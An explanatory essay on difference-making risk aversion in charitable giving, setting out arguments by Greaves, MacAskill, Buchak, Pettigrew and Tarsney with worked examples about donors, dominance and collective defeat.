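# Difference-making risk aversion: should altruists want to be sure they mattered?

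## Risk aversion about the world and risk aversion about one's own difference

Difference-making risk aversion is an attitude towards one's own efforts to do good. A person who has it prefers a modest benefit that they are nearly sure to bring about to a long shot, even when the long shot does somewhat more good on average. It differs from risk aversion about how the world turns out, and the two can lead to opposite choices. The name comes from Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024. They argue that the attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring one option to another exactly when, and because, it is better.

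Their main examples are two donors. Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is considering two charities, the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which runs deworming programmes. He thinks both do a great deal of good per dollar on average, with the malaria charity doing slightly more. But he also thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. If he gives everything to one charity, he therefore runs a 50% risk of achieving nothing. Splitting the money reduces that risk to 25% if the two programmes succeed or fail independently, so he splits it.

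Evie also has $1,000. She is convinced that preventing premature human extinction is so valuable that work on it is, on average, the most cost-effective use of her money. She also knows that her gift will almost certainly change nothing, since the chance that it makes the difference between extinction and survival is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. A global health charity would do far less good if it succeeded, but it is much more likely to succeed, so Evie gives to global health. Greaves and colleagues think many real donors choose as these two do, but this is an anecdotal impression, and they cite no survey.

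### Expected value, risk and ambiguity

The usual standard for such choices is expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Both donors do poorly by this standard. If every dollar does as much good as the last, the expected value of splitting a gift lies between the expected values of giving it all to one charity or the other, so Mustafa cannot do better by splitting his $1,000 than by giving it all to the charity he rates higher. Evie, by her own estimate of the stakes, gives up an enormous amount of expected value.

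An agent is risk averse about some quantity if she prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average, such as $100 for certain over an even chance of $50 or $150. More generally, she dislikes any change that keeps the average fixed but spreads the possible amounts further apart. The standard explanation is diminishing returns. If each extra dollar adds less to her welfare than the one before, losing $50 lowers her welfare more than gaining $50 raises it.

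Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are well known. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, illustrate it with Daniel Ellsberg's two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mixture of red and black. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they bet on, although no estimate of the second urn's contents could make it the worse bet for both colours. A donor with this attitude might favour bednets because researchers have measured their effects, while any figure for the chance of averting extinction is partly guesswork.

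### What counts as the difference one makes

Risk aversion is always about some quantity, and for the two donors that quantity seems to be the difference they themselves make. Altruists readily use that phrase. Effective altruism is the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and MacAskill, one of the four who now warn about the phrase, wrote in 2015 that the movement is about trying to make the most difference one can.

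"Making a difference" has at least two meanings. Suppose Abdullah and Jacinta are each walking past a pond when they see a child drowning, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to rescue the child, but Jacinta wants to do good and wants to be the rescuer herself, so she jumps in before he can. If her difference is whatever she directly causes, she has saved a life. If it is how things go when she jumps compared with how they go when she stays on the bank, she has made things worse, because the child would have been better off with Abdullah. Greaves and colleagues think Jacinta's preference is obviously not benevolent, and they set the direct causal meaning aside. They then use "difference" to mean how much better the outcome is if a person acts than if she does nothing.

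The baseline is therefore "doing nothing", which is hard to define. The paper grants the notion for the sake of argument, since if no coherent version exists, preferences that depend on it already have a problem. One could instead drop the baseline and compare options in pairs, asking what difference it makes to choose one over the other. Combined with risk aversion, however, this leads to circular preferences, and it does not seem to be what people mean when they say they want to make a difference.

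Once a baseline is set, we can distinguish two kinds of risk aversion. Outcome risk aversion (called axiological risk aversion in the 2022 paper) gives extra weight to the worse ways the whole world could turn out. Difference-making risk aversion is a preference for making a more certain difference oneself over making a more variable one with the same or somewhat higher expected value. The distinction doesn't matter for someone who maximises expected value, since subtracting the same baseline from every option leaves their order unchanged. It matters a good deal for a risk-averse person, because the subtraction removes all the uncertainty in the world that her own act does not affect.

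Mustafa worries about a 50% chance that his own gift fails, which doesn't measure how badly the world might go. The distinction is starker for Evie, who is put off by the tiny probability that her gift makes the difference. The probability of extinction is separate and possibly large, and a person who fears bad outcomes for the world would seem to have every reason to reduce it. Similarly, a rule of ignoring very small probabilities supports Evie's reluctance only if she applies it to her own chance of making a difference.

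### Buchak's rule and three kinds of programme

Lara Buchak's decision rule, risk-weighted expected utility, makes these comparisons exact. It allows a person to care more about the worse outcomes of a gamble without assuming that good things have diminishing value. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* (Buchak 2023) introduces the rule with the example of a trip to the beach. The day is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its expected value is 4.

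One can reach the same 4 by climbing through the levels. The trip is worth at least 2 for certain; there is a probability of 0.8 of getting at least 1 more than that, and a probability of 0.4 of getting a further 3. Buchak's rule applies a risk function, r, to the probability of each step up. For three outcomes worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the value of the gamble is

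u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂).

If r leaves probabilities as they are, this is ordinary expected value. A risk-avoidant person's r shrinks probabilities, and small ones proportionally more. In the example, r squares each probability, so 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 + 0.48 = 3.12.

Buchak then considers a choice very like Evie's. In her toy model, the world may suffer a very bad event, worth −100, or enjoy a very good one, worth 100; otherwise its value is 0. A steady programme, such as bednets or cash transfers, adds slightly more than 1 in the neutral case. What she calls existential insurance, such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the probability of the bad event by 0.01. An existential lottery ticket (her example is colonising Mars) raises the probability of the good event by 0.01. Each option adds 1 to expected value.

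A risk-avoidant agent ranks the insurance first, the steady programme second and the lottery ticket last, because she most wants to improve the situations that would otherwise be worst. Buchak doesn't specify the probabilities of the two extreme events. The figures in the third column below come from setting each at 5% and squaring probabilities as in the beach example. The figures in the last column are calculated the same way, but for the difference the donor makes compared with doing nothing.

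| Programme | Gain in expected value | Gain in the risk-weighted value of the world | Risk-weighted value of the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady programme | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Existential insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.01 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Measured by the difference the donor makes, the steady programme has a 90% chance of adding about 1.1, while the insurance and the lottery ticket each have a 1% chance of adding 100. A donor who is cautious about the state of the world ranks insurance first, but the same degree of caution about her own contribution puts the steady programme far ahead. It also leaves her indifferent between averting a catastrophe and buying a ticket to paradise, which is odd for someone who calls herself cautious. Evie's choice makes sense only by the last column. Buchak makes the general point that when the programmes are equally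 good on average, neither risk aversion nor risk seeking about the world ever gives a reason to pick the one that is certain to help.

Ambiguity aversion can give such a reason. Suppose the insurance might lower the probability of catastrophe by anything from 0 to 0.02. Its expected gain is then between 0 and 2. An agent who puts three quarters of the weight on the pessimistic end values the insurance at 0.5, half of what the steady programme offers. Someone averse to both risk and ambiguity could prefer either option, depending on which aversion is stronger.

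But this result assumes that the probabilities of the world's existing dangers are known, when they are not. Greaves and MacAskill use the urns again to show why this matters. Suppose you already stand to win $100 if the ambiguous urn yields a red ball, and someone offers you a second bet, on black, from whichever urn you like. If you choose the ambiguous urn again, you are certain to win one of the two bets, so your total winnings are no longer ambiguous, even though the benefit the second bet adds is ambiguous. Published estimates of extinction risk already range from about 1% to 50%, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason why funding pandemic preparedness should increase that uncertainty. If they are right, ambiguity aversion helps Evie only when she directs it at her own contribution. They also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, a common but disputed view.

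### When splitting a donation makes sense

Buchak's results are more favourable to Mustafa. She imagines a donor dividing $200 between two charities, where each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity works as well as hoped and 1 unit if it doesn't. If both are equally likely to work well, a risk-avoidant donor should give $100 to each, unless one works well exactly when the other does. The case for splitting is strongest when one charity does well only if the other does badly, as may happen with research programmes based on rival theories of what causes Alzheimer's disease. Splitting can still be the right choice even if one charity does slightly less good on average.

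All this assumes what Buchak calls a flat status quo, meaning that nothing else in the world is uncertain. Without that assumption she finds three situations in which a risk-avoidant donor may do better to give everything to one charity:

- One of the charities insures against a danger that already exists, such as a disease that may or may not be present in the population.
- Other donors are already putting far more into one charity, so that the way to hedge the total is to give everything to its rival.
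- The background uncertainty is so wide, with such extreme possibilities at the edges, that giving everything to the charity with the higher expected value is at least as likely to reach every level of total good, and likelier to reach some.

The last of these could easily describe Mustafa, who thinks one charity is slightly better and whose $1,000 is tiny compared with everything else that is uncertain about the future. Greaves and colleagues say that outcome risk aversion doesn't justify hedging in any case like his. That is a little too strong, because Buchak's results leave a weak case for hedging by a single small donor, and a real one when the sums are large enough to outweigh the background uncertainty, as when all donors decide together. Buchak also sees why small donors might split their money anyway. A person who wants to do the most good with her own money in particular starts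 from "no difference made", which carries no risk, so she has assumed a flat status quo by definition.

On a stricter view, altruists should not be risk averse. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences...*, concludes that risk aversion cannot justify an altruist in splitting a donation, at least for a one-off gift. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be risk averse about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others, which in simple cases means giving to one charity. In more realistic cases there are some good reasons to give to several, but he thinks the most persuasive of them apply to large grant-making institutions and not to the typical donor.

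### Could caution about the world count against survival?

In Buchak's toy model, insurance against catastrophe is the best option because catastrophe is the worst possible outcome. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) similarly wrote that risk aversion seems to strengthen the case for work on the long-run future, since that work mostly aims to prevent catastrophes. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, disputes the assumption that such a catastrophe is the worst outcome. Longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future, treat extinction as the disaster to avoid. But if humanity survives, its future could be long and miserable, which would be far worse.

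His model has four possible futures. The unit of value is one year of human life lived with extraordinary pleasure.

| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

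A donor can support the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a painless end to humanity and raises the probability of extinction by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund has far higher expected value, adding about a billion units.

Pettigrew then applies Buchak's rule with the risk function R(x) = xᵏ, where a larger k means more aversion to risk. He reports that for k above 1.5 the order reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. A k of 1.5 represents moderate caution. For example, a birdwatcher with that k would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none as much as seeing about 35 for certain.

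The Happy Future Fund raises the probabilities of the long happy future and the long miserable one in the same proportion, and their values are equally far from zero, so the ranking depends mainly on which has more weight. In expected value, the happy future has 100 times as much weight. But 1 in 100,000 raised to the power 1.4 is 1 in 10 million, which is also the probability of the miserable future, and the rule does not shrink the weight of the worst outcome. The mediocre futures add a little to the case for survival, and on these figures the ranking reverses at an exponent of about 1.41.

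Pettigrew shows that the result holds across a wide range of probabilities of extinction, including the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6. It is more sensitive to other assumptions. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is again the better choice if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, or if both charities spend enough of the money on improving whatever future there is. The probability of the long miserable future matters most. If it is 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 10 million, and the rest of the model is unchanged, no moderate degree of risk aversion favours the Quiet End Foundation, because the benefit of replacing extinction with a mediocre future then exceeds the added danger. It is hard to see what evidence could show which of those two probabilities is right. Pettigrew is agnostic about whether to accept his conclusion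 or treat it as a refutation of the theory of value that leads to it.

None of this justifies Evie's reasoning. A donor to the Quiet End Foundation changes the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, so her money will almost certainly achieve nothing either. She gives because she dreads a miserable future. Anyone who mainly wants to be sure of having helped would avoid both charities.

By 2022 Greaves and colleagues were writing that outcome risk aversion can either strengthen or weaken the case for preventing catastrophes. For details they cite a manuscript by Greaves, Mogensen and MacAskill, which the 2021 paper also cites. The manuscript does not seem to have been published. Mogensen's publication list on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, did not include it in June 2026.

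Pettigrew's second argument is meant to apply even to people who do not mind risk. In his example, the leader of a roped climbing party must decide whether to attempt a stretch where her fall would injure everyone. Five of the eight climbers would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because someone making a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He adapts this from Buchak's principle that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Since most people are risk averse, and future people probably will be too, he infers that everybody should choose cautiously on their behalf.

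Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, objects to that inference. It is much less clear what respecting people's caution requires when the choice affects who will exist than when the people are members of a climbing party. Mogensen (2024), the published version, argues that no known way of combining different people's interests both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. Pettigrew replied in a blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), taking the core of the objection to be a tension between Buchak's reasons for her principle and total utilitarianism. His first argument does not need the principle, because it relies only on the donor's own attitude to risk.

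## The argument that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence

If benevolence means preferring whatever is better, an attitude conflicts with benevolence when it leads people to prefer something worse. Greaves and colleagues begin with a case without uncertainty. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and plans to join the rescue. If the disaster is severe, his help will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save two and one will still die. Someone who always wants to make the biggest difference he can would hope for the severe disaster. This is an ugly hope, but it can't lead Jon to do anything harmful, because he has no control over the landslide. If he could control it, the extra deaths would count as part of the difference he made, and he would choose the mild one.

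Risk aversion about one's own difference can affect real choices, and Greaves and colleagues give two arguments that it leads to bad ones. One concerns a person acting alone, and the other several people acting at once.

### The coin example

Someone is about to flip a fair coin, and an agent must choose between doing nothing, option A and option B. The table shows how good the world would be under each option, followed by the difference the agent makes compared with doing nothing. The quantity x is a small bonus.

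| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Difference if heads | Difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

A and B both guarantee a world worth at least 10, and both give an even chance of at least 20. Only B gives any chance of 20 + x. B therefore stochastically dominates A: it is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness, and more likely to reach some levels.

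The argument's first premise is that a benevolent person never prefers a stochastically dominated option. To support it, Greaves and colleagues add an option C, worth 10 on heads and 20 on tails. B is just as good as C on heads and better on tails, so B is better than C. A and C offer the same chances of the same outcomes, with heads and tails swapped, so someone who cares about how good the world is should be indifferent between them. She should therefore prefer B to A.

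The other premise is that a person with difference-making risk aversion will sometimes prefer A. A makes a difference of 10 for certain, while B is equally likely to make a difference of 0 or 20 + x. When x is zero, the averages are equal and B is more spread out, so she strictly prefers A, and a small enough bonus x won't change her mind. Suppose she values each difference at its square root, a simple model of risk aversion. A is then worth √10, or about 3.16, and B is worth half of √(20 + x), so she prefers A whenever x is below 20. (The working paper gives this threshold as 2.5, but its own numbers give 20.) With x at 19, she turns down an option that makes almost twice as much difference on average.

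She goes wrong because she ignores what happens if she does nothing. B does all its good on tails, when the world would otherwise be at its worst, so it insures the world even though it is a gamble for her. The example depends on B's benefit matching the world's shortfall on tails. If x is 2, B dominates A only when the world without her would be between 10 and 12 points better on heads than on tails. A defender could reasonably say that she will seldom meet such a case, but a single case shows that she doesn't always prefer what is better.

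### Could a defender accept a weaker principle?

Another response is to reject the first premise and accept only statewise dominance, the principle that one should never choose an option that is at least as bad in every state of the world and worse in some. Difference-making risk aversion is consistent with that principle when one person acts alone. Statewise dominance doesn't rule out choosing A, because A is better than B if the coin lands heads.

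Accepting only statewise dominance is consistent but hard to justify. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that we can turn stochastic dominance into statewise dominance by rearranging outcomes across equally likely states, as when we swap the outcomes of A to get C. Anyone who accepts only statewise dominance must therefore say that it matters which state a good outcome falls in, even when the states are equally likely and the outcomes are equally good. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits stochastically dominated options. Buchak's rule also forbids them when the agent applies it to the value of the world.

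A defender has a reason to care which outcomes occur in which states, because the difference she makes is a comparison, within a state, between what happens and what would have happened without her. But this reason concerns her relation to the outcome, not how good the world is, so by giving it she concedes that her preference isn't purely benevolent. Greaves and colleagues claim little more than that. They also think that benevolence is the most important consideration in many situations, and that many people who have these preferences believe they are being benevolent. They don't assume that benevolence is the only thing that matters morally, or claim that preferences about one's own difference are always wrong.

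### Rio and Renzo

The argument about several people uses two agents, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between two projects, Safe and Risky. Safe saves two lives for certain but does harm equivalent to losing x lives. Risky has an equal chance of saving four lives or none, and if both agents choose it, exactly one of them saves four lives.

Suppose x is 0.5 and both agents value the difference they make at its square root. Safe is then worth √1.5, or about 1.22, to each of them, and Risky is worth half of √4, which is 1. Both therefore choose Safe, whatever the other does. Together they do as much good as saving three lives, but if both had chosen Risky, they would have saved four for certain.

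This is collective defeat, in which agents who each follow their own preferences end up with a result that is certainly worse than another they could have produced together. Greaves and colleagues argue that truly benevolent preferences cannot lead to collective defeat, but difference-making risk aversion does. They conclude that the attitude is not truly benevolent. In a talk about the work, Greaves is more tentative about the claim that benevolent preferences cannot do this, calling it "thorny".

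However, benevolent people can also end up with a worse outcome than they could have reached together. Two friends meeting for lunch may go to different restaurants because each guessed wrongly about the other, or both go to the worse restaurant because they can't talk and each expects the other to go there. People who disagree about the facts may also work against each other while pursuing the same goal. False beliefs, poor communication or factual disagreement can explain these failures. But Rio and Renzo agree about the probabilities, each knows what the other will do, and they could talk for as long as they liked, and they would still choose Safe. Greaves and colleagues conclude that only the pair's preferences can explain their failure.

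They make this precise by defining strong collective defeat. It requires that the agents assign the same probabilities to everything outside their control, and that every stable combination of choices is certainly worse than some other combination. A combination is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if nobody would prefer to change their own choice while the others keep theirs. Strong collective defeat cannot happen to people who all maximise expected value on a shared scale, because the combination with the highest expected value is always stable for them and no other combination can be certainly better.

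However, some people who care only about the world can also suffer strong collective defeat. Greaves and colleagues describe Hong and Liu, who both want to save as many lives as possible and give no weight to their own roles. Hong is risk averse about the total number saved, and Liu is risk neutral. They face a choice in which each prefers option B whatever the other does. With suitable numbers, they save 49 lives if a coin lands heads and 149 if it lands tails, when they could have saved 50 and 150 by both choosing A.

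Greaves and colleagues offer two responses. Benevolence may require one particular degree of risk aversion, in which case Hong or Liu isn't fully benevolent. Or the definition may need to exclude cases in which people differ in risk aversion, much as it already excludes cases in which they differ about probabilities. The first is a strong claim to base on one example, and the second makes the definition look tailored to the conclusion. They admit that the argument isn't "entirely watertight", since someone could deny that benevolence has anything to do with avoiding collective defeat. They find that position unattractive, since benevolence seems to count as a virtue partly because things tend to go better when people have it, including when many do.

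Rio and Renzo could also avoid the worse outcome by signing a binding agreement to choose Risky together. Suppose Renzo will choose Safe if Rio doesn't sign. By signing, Rio raises the total from 1.5 to 4, a certain difference of 2.5, which is more than the 1.5 she gets from choosing Safe. Renzo can reason the same way. So their attitude leads to the worse outcome only when they can't bind each other. But two benevolent donors wouldn't need a contract, and real donors rarely have one. An agreement like this wouldn't solve the problem in the coin example, which makes that example the stronger argument.

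Collective defeat also affects people who are averse to ambiguity in the difference they make. Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of Ellsberg's two urns, Bussaba on black and Rochana on red. A win on the urn with known contents saves 10 lives, and a win on the ambiguous urn does good equivalent to saving 10.5. If they choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins, so they should both choose the ambiguous one. Suppose each thinks her chance of winning there could be anything from 40% to 60%. If both put more than about 62% of the weight on the pessimistic end, they will choose the known urn and together save only 10 lives. The dominance argument doesn't apply here, because a person can be averse to ambiguity in her own difference and still always prefer the stochastically dominant option.

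### Whose difference, and over how long?

Rio and Renzo would choose well if they were risk averse about the difference they make together. The two Risky projects are certain to save four lives between them, so a pair with this risk aversion would pick both. Greaves and colleagues accept that strong collective defeat cannot occur within a group whose members reason this way, but they ask why the group should consist of just these two people.

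Suppose there are four equally likely states of the world, and an altruist has five options. One saves one life in every state. Each of the other four saves five lives in a different state and none in the rest. If she values her impact at the square root of the number of lives she saves, the sure option is worth 1 and each long shot has an expected value of about 0.56, so acting alone she chooses the sure option. Four such people acting separately save four lives. If they coordinate and each takes a different long shot, they save five for certain. But the same reasoning applies to four strangers, and neither friendship nor membership of an organisation explains why the calculation should include only one group. Similarly, an adviser to many donors may see that varied long shots would make the total good both larger and more reliable, while each donor wants something safer.

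The period over which she measures her difference matters just as much. Suppose one person faces this choice ten times, with the states determined independently each time. If she considers each occasion separately, she takes the sure option every time and saves ten lives. If she values the total over all ten, she prefers ten long shots to ten sure options, by about 3.33 to 3.16. She might therefore plan at the start to take the long shots, then abandon the plan on the last occasion if she considers only the choice that remains. Different periods lead to different choices, and it's hard to see why a day, a year or a career should be the right one.

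Greaves and colleagues suspect that widening the group will lead back to ordinary benevolence. I expect it to stop short of that, because even a group containing everyone doesn't include nature. If all of humanity faces the coin example and is cautious about the difference it makes together, it will still choose A and end up with the dominated option. Widening the group solves the problem of collective defeat but doesn't answer the dominance argument.

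### Are real choices like this?

In the coin example, B pays off exactly when the world would otherwise be worse. Ordinary choices between charities lack this link, but that alone may not protect them from the argument. Suppose the value of everything a donor can't affect is independent of how her gift turns out, and the worst result of the safer gift is better than the worst result of the riskier one. If there is a limit to how bad the rest of the world could be, the riskier gift cannot dominate, because the worst possible overall outcome is slightly better with the safer gift.

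Tarsney shows that this reassurance can fail when there is no such limit. A gift that saves one life for certain lifts the world over a given level of total goodness if the world would otherwise fall short by less than one life. A gift with an even chance of saving three lives does so if it succeeds and the shortfall would otherwise be less than three. If our uncertainty about the rest of the world is very wide, a shortfall of less than three lives is about three times as likely as a shortfall of less than one. The riskier gift works only half the time, but it still gives the world a better chance of reaching that level, and the same is true of every other level. The result requires the probability of extreme possibilities to fall more slowly than it does on a normal bell curve.

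The uncertainty needn't be enormous. In Tarsney's illustration, the agent is 95% sure that the value of everything else lies within a range equivalent to 1,000 lives, which he considers implausibly narrow for anyone who cares about the total value of the world. She can do nothing, or take a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has the higher expected value if the chance of saving two exceeds 25%, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance exceeds about 25.226%. A cautious person may decline the gamble if the chance is between those two figures, but has almost no room for caution above them.

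This sharpens Buchak's point that wide background uncertainty can count against splitting a small donation, as Mustafa does. Suppose a gift would save 2.02 lives if the malaria charity works and 2 if the deworming charity works, and that each has an independent 50% chance of working. By Tarsney's theorem, giving everything to the malaria charity dominates an even split even under his narrow range of uncertainty, though the malaria charity's advantage is only 1%.

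Evie's choice is different because her long shot has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of success. A long shot can't raise the probability of reaching any level of goodness by more than its own chance of succeeding, however large the prize. With Tarsney's narrow range, no gift with less than about a 0.6% chance of success can dominate saving one life for certain. For Evie's long shot to dominate, her uncertainty about the rest of the world would have to be roughly a trillion trillion times as wide as the good her safer gift would do.

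Some estimates of what is at stake in the future are large enough for the theorem to apply, such as Nick Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² possible future lives, which Tarsney cites. But much of that uncertainty concerns the future that Evie's gift might save, and the theorem requires uncertainty that is independent of what the gift does, such as uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe. Also, if survival could lead to the long and miserable future in Pettigrew's model, preventing extinction makes the worst outcome slightly more likely, while bednets do not. So if we consider only his four futures, the long shot doesn't dominate bednets. Evie's preference for global health probably isn't dominated on modest assumptions about the background, but anyone who is vastly uncertain about the rest of the universe can't be confident of that.

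A defender could also treat Tarsney's result as a reason to distrust stochastic dominance. If the donor learned the exact value of everything else, whatever it was, the dominance would disappear and she could again choose the safer gift. It is odd that she must reject that gift when she doesn't know the value, even though she could choose it whatever the value turned out to be. The defender might also object to a rule that forces the donor to take long shots whenever her uncertainty is wide enough. These are serious reasons to resist applying stochastic dominance to real charities, but they don't help with the coin example, where B dominates A without any uncertainty beyond the coin.

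### The trouble with the baseline

So far, the donor has measured the difference she makes against "doing nothing". Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, have reason to object to giving this option a special role. Inaction has consequences too, and it seems arbitrary to count the effects of acting as risks while treating those of inaction as fixed.

The baseline also creates a practical problem, since almost any act has unpredictable side effects. Suppose that a donation indirectly causes a storm to strike in exactly the cases where it would otherwise have missed. The storm is no more likely than before, but the donor now has an even chance of having caused a disaster and an even chance of having prevented one, while doing nothing is certain to make no difference. If she is risk averse about the difference she makes, she prefers to do nothing, even if the donation also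 does a little good. Donations for bednets have unpredictable side effects too, because saving lives changes populations, economies and the number of animals that people eat, so an attitude that seemed to favour reliable charities may favour no charity at all.

If the baseline is whatever would happen anyway, difference-making risk aversion also favors existing plans. For example, a foundation may be about to fund a project with an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 90 units of harm, and an adviser could persuade it to fund something that does 6 units of good for certain. If the foundation is cautious about the difference it makes, it would welcome the safer project, because it compares both projects with doing nothing. But the adviser compares outcomes with the foundation's current plan. Speaking up has an even chance of making things 94 units worse or 96 units better, so if she is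 cautious enough, she stays silent. She and the foundation have the same attitude and information but disagree because they use different baselines.

One repair is to give less than proportional weight to both large harms and large benefits. The arctangent function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out in both directions, does this. In the storm example, the possible disaster and the possible rescue then cancel out, and the bias towards inaction goes away. But the donor becomes risk seeking about harm, so she would rather take an even chance of doing two units of harm than do one unit for certain. She also still chooses A in the coin example when the bonus is small, and Rio and Renzo still choose Safe.

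A more thorough repair has the donor rank each option's outcomes from worst to best, and then compare the worst with the worst and the best with the best, ignoring which state each belongs to. In the coin example, doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. The differences are now 10 and 10 for A, and 10 and 10 + x for B, so she chooses B. With this method she never prefers a stochastically dominated option, and she is indifferent about moving the storm. It doesn't help Rio and Renzo, who still choose Safe with the earlier numbers. It also loses much of the attitude's appeal, since the "difference" may compare what happens on tails with what would have happened on heads, which is not a difference that anyone makes. Her choices also come to depend on the welfare of people and animals she can't affect, because their welfare affects how the outcomes rank.

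## Meaning, warm glow and other reasons for wanting to be sure of having helped

If caution about one's own difference isn't benevolence, it may express another motive that could justify it. Greaves and colleagues suggest that many people with these preferences want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who saves many children by paying for bednets has done something significant with her life. If she spends the same money on preventing extinction and it changes nothing, she has given up comforts for no result. They allow for exceptions, since some people don't believe the case for extinction work, and others may feel that compassion or justice demands more urgently that they help the world's poor.

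The same desire would explain why Jon hopes for a severe landslide, which would let him save more people. Greaves and colleagues compare this to a hope about Jon's own life. Suppose he might have either a disease that takes 20 years off his life, six of which he can win back through rigorous therapy, or a milder one that takes three years, two of which he can win back. It would be crazy to hope for the severe disease so that he could save more years, since he would die 13 years sooner. They see no reason to think differently about the townspeople's lives.

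*When and why the pursuit of meaning increases charitable giving* describes four experiments in which people who focused on living a meaningful life said they would donate more than people who focused on pleasure or on nothing in particular. Its explanation is that pursuing meaning makes people want to feel connected to others. That desire might favour charities that help identifiable people, but there is no obvious reason it would favour charities with a high probability of success.

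### Is it coherent to seek meaning this way?

The philosopher Susan Wolf's account of meaning gives the cautious donor some support. According to *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, Wolf thinks a meaningful life is one in which a person is actively and "at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects whose value goes beyond their appeal to her. If success is part of meaning, a donor whose long shot fails has missed out on some meaning, however good her intentions. The article's own, less flattering explanation is that we want meaningful lives because we are anxious about disappearing from the universe without a trace, so we pursue achievements that make death seem less final.

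Greaves and colleagues doubt that the appeal to meaning is coherent for most people who would make it. These people want to give their lives meaning by being benevolent. Once they accept that a preference conflicts with benevolence, it makes little sense for them to think that acting on it would add more meaning than acting benevolently.

The paper compares this with Bernard Williams's example of Jim, who can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them himself. Most philosophers think he should shoot, but many also see a strong moral reason against it that competes with benevolence. A cautious donor is less able to appeal to a competing reason, because she usually intends her caution as benevolence.

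This charge depends on where meaning comes from. If it comes from living benevolently, a life of failed long shots can still be meaningful, and choosing safer gifts adds no meaning. If it requires success, as Wolf thinks, a donor can coherently want both to help and to succeed, and wanting to succeed may favour a safer gift. But the donor then has to admit that she is sacrificing some of other people's welfare for something she wants for herself. In the coin example, she could be sacrificing almost half the good she would otherwise do on average.

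Wolf's condition doesn't clearly favour small, reliable projects either. Almost any one of the people who worked to eradicate smallpox could have stayed at home without changing the result, yet they all took part in a project that succeeded.

Bradley Monton puts more weight on what the donor gives up. As Greaves and colleagues describe his 2019 article *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, he argues that it isn't rational for an altruist to maximise expected value when her sacrifice will almost certainly achieve nothing, because no gain in meaning would make up for her loss. This argument applies best to someone deciding whether to give up her own comforts. A foundation officer who allocates other people's money sacrifices nothing whichever project she funds, so she can't use the argument to defend choosing the safer one.

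### Altruism, warm glow and personal impact

A purely altruistic donor cares about how much good gets done, regardless of who does it. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, added a second motive, warm glow, which is the satisfaction a giver gets from giving, apart from the good the gift does. Suppose the government taxes a regular donor $10 and passes the money to her favourite charity. If she is purely altruistic, she gives $10 less, so she and the charity have the same amounts as before. If she also enjoys giving, she reduces her gift by less than $10, because paying the tax doesn't give her that satisfaction. In an experiment that measured how much people reduce their own gifts when others give, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found that warm glow was weak and that altruism largely explained why people gave.

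*A theory of impact philanthropy* (Duncan, 2004) described a third type, the impact philanthropist, who wants to make a difference personally. Other people's donations can make her giving less fulfilling, because they leave less for her to do. As Duncan puts it, she "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves." Jon has the same problem when the landslide is mild.

Of these motives, only the desire for personal impact leads directly to difference-making risk aversion, because an impact philanthropist gets what she wants only if her own gift succeeds. A pure altruist may be risk-averse about how the world goes, but she doesn't especially care whether her own gift is the one that works. Warm glow from the act of giving doesn't depend on the result. Even if the glow depends on believing that the gift worked, a donor who never finds out can keep it by assuming that it did.

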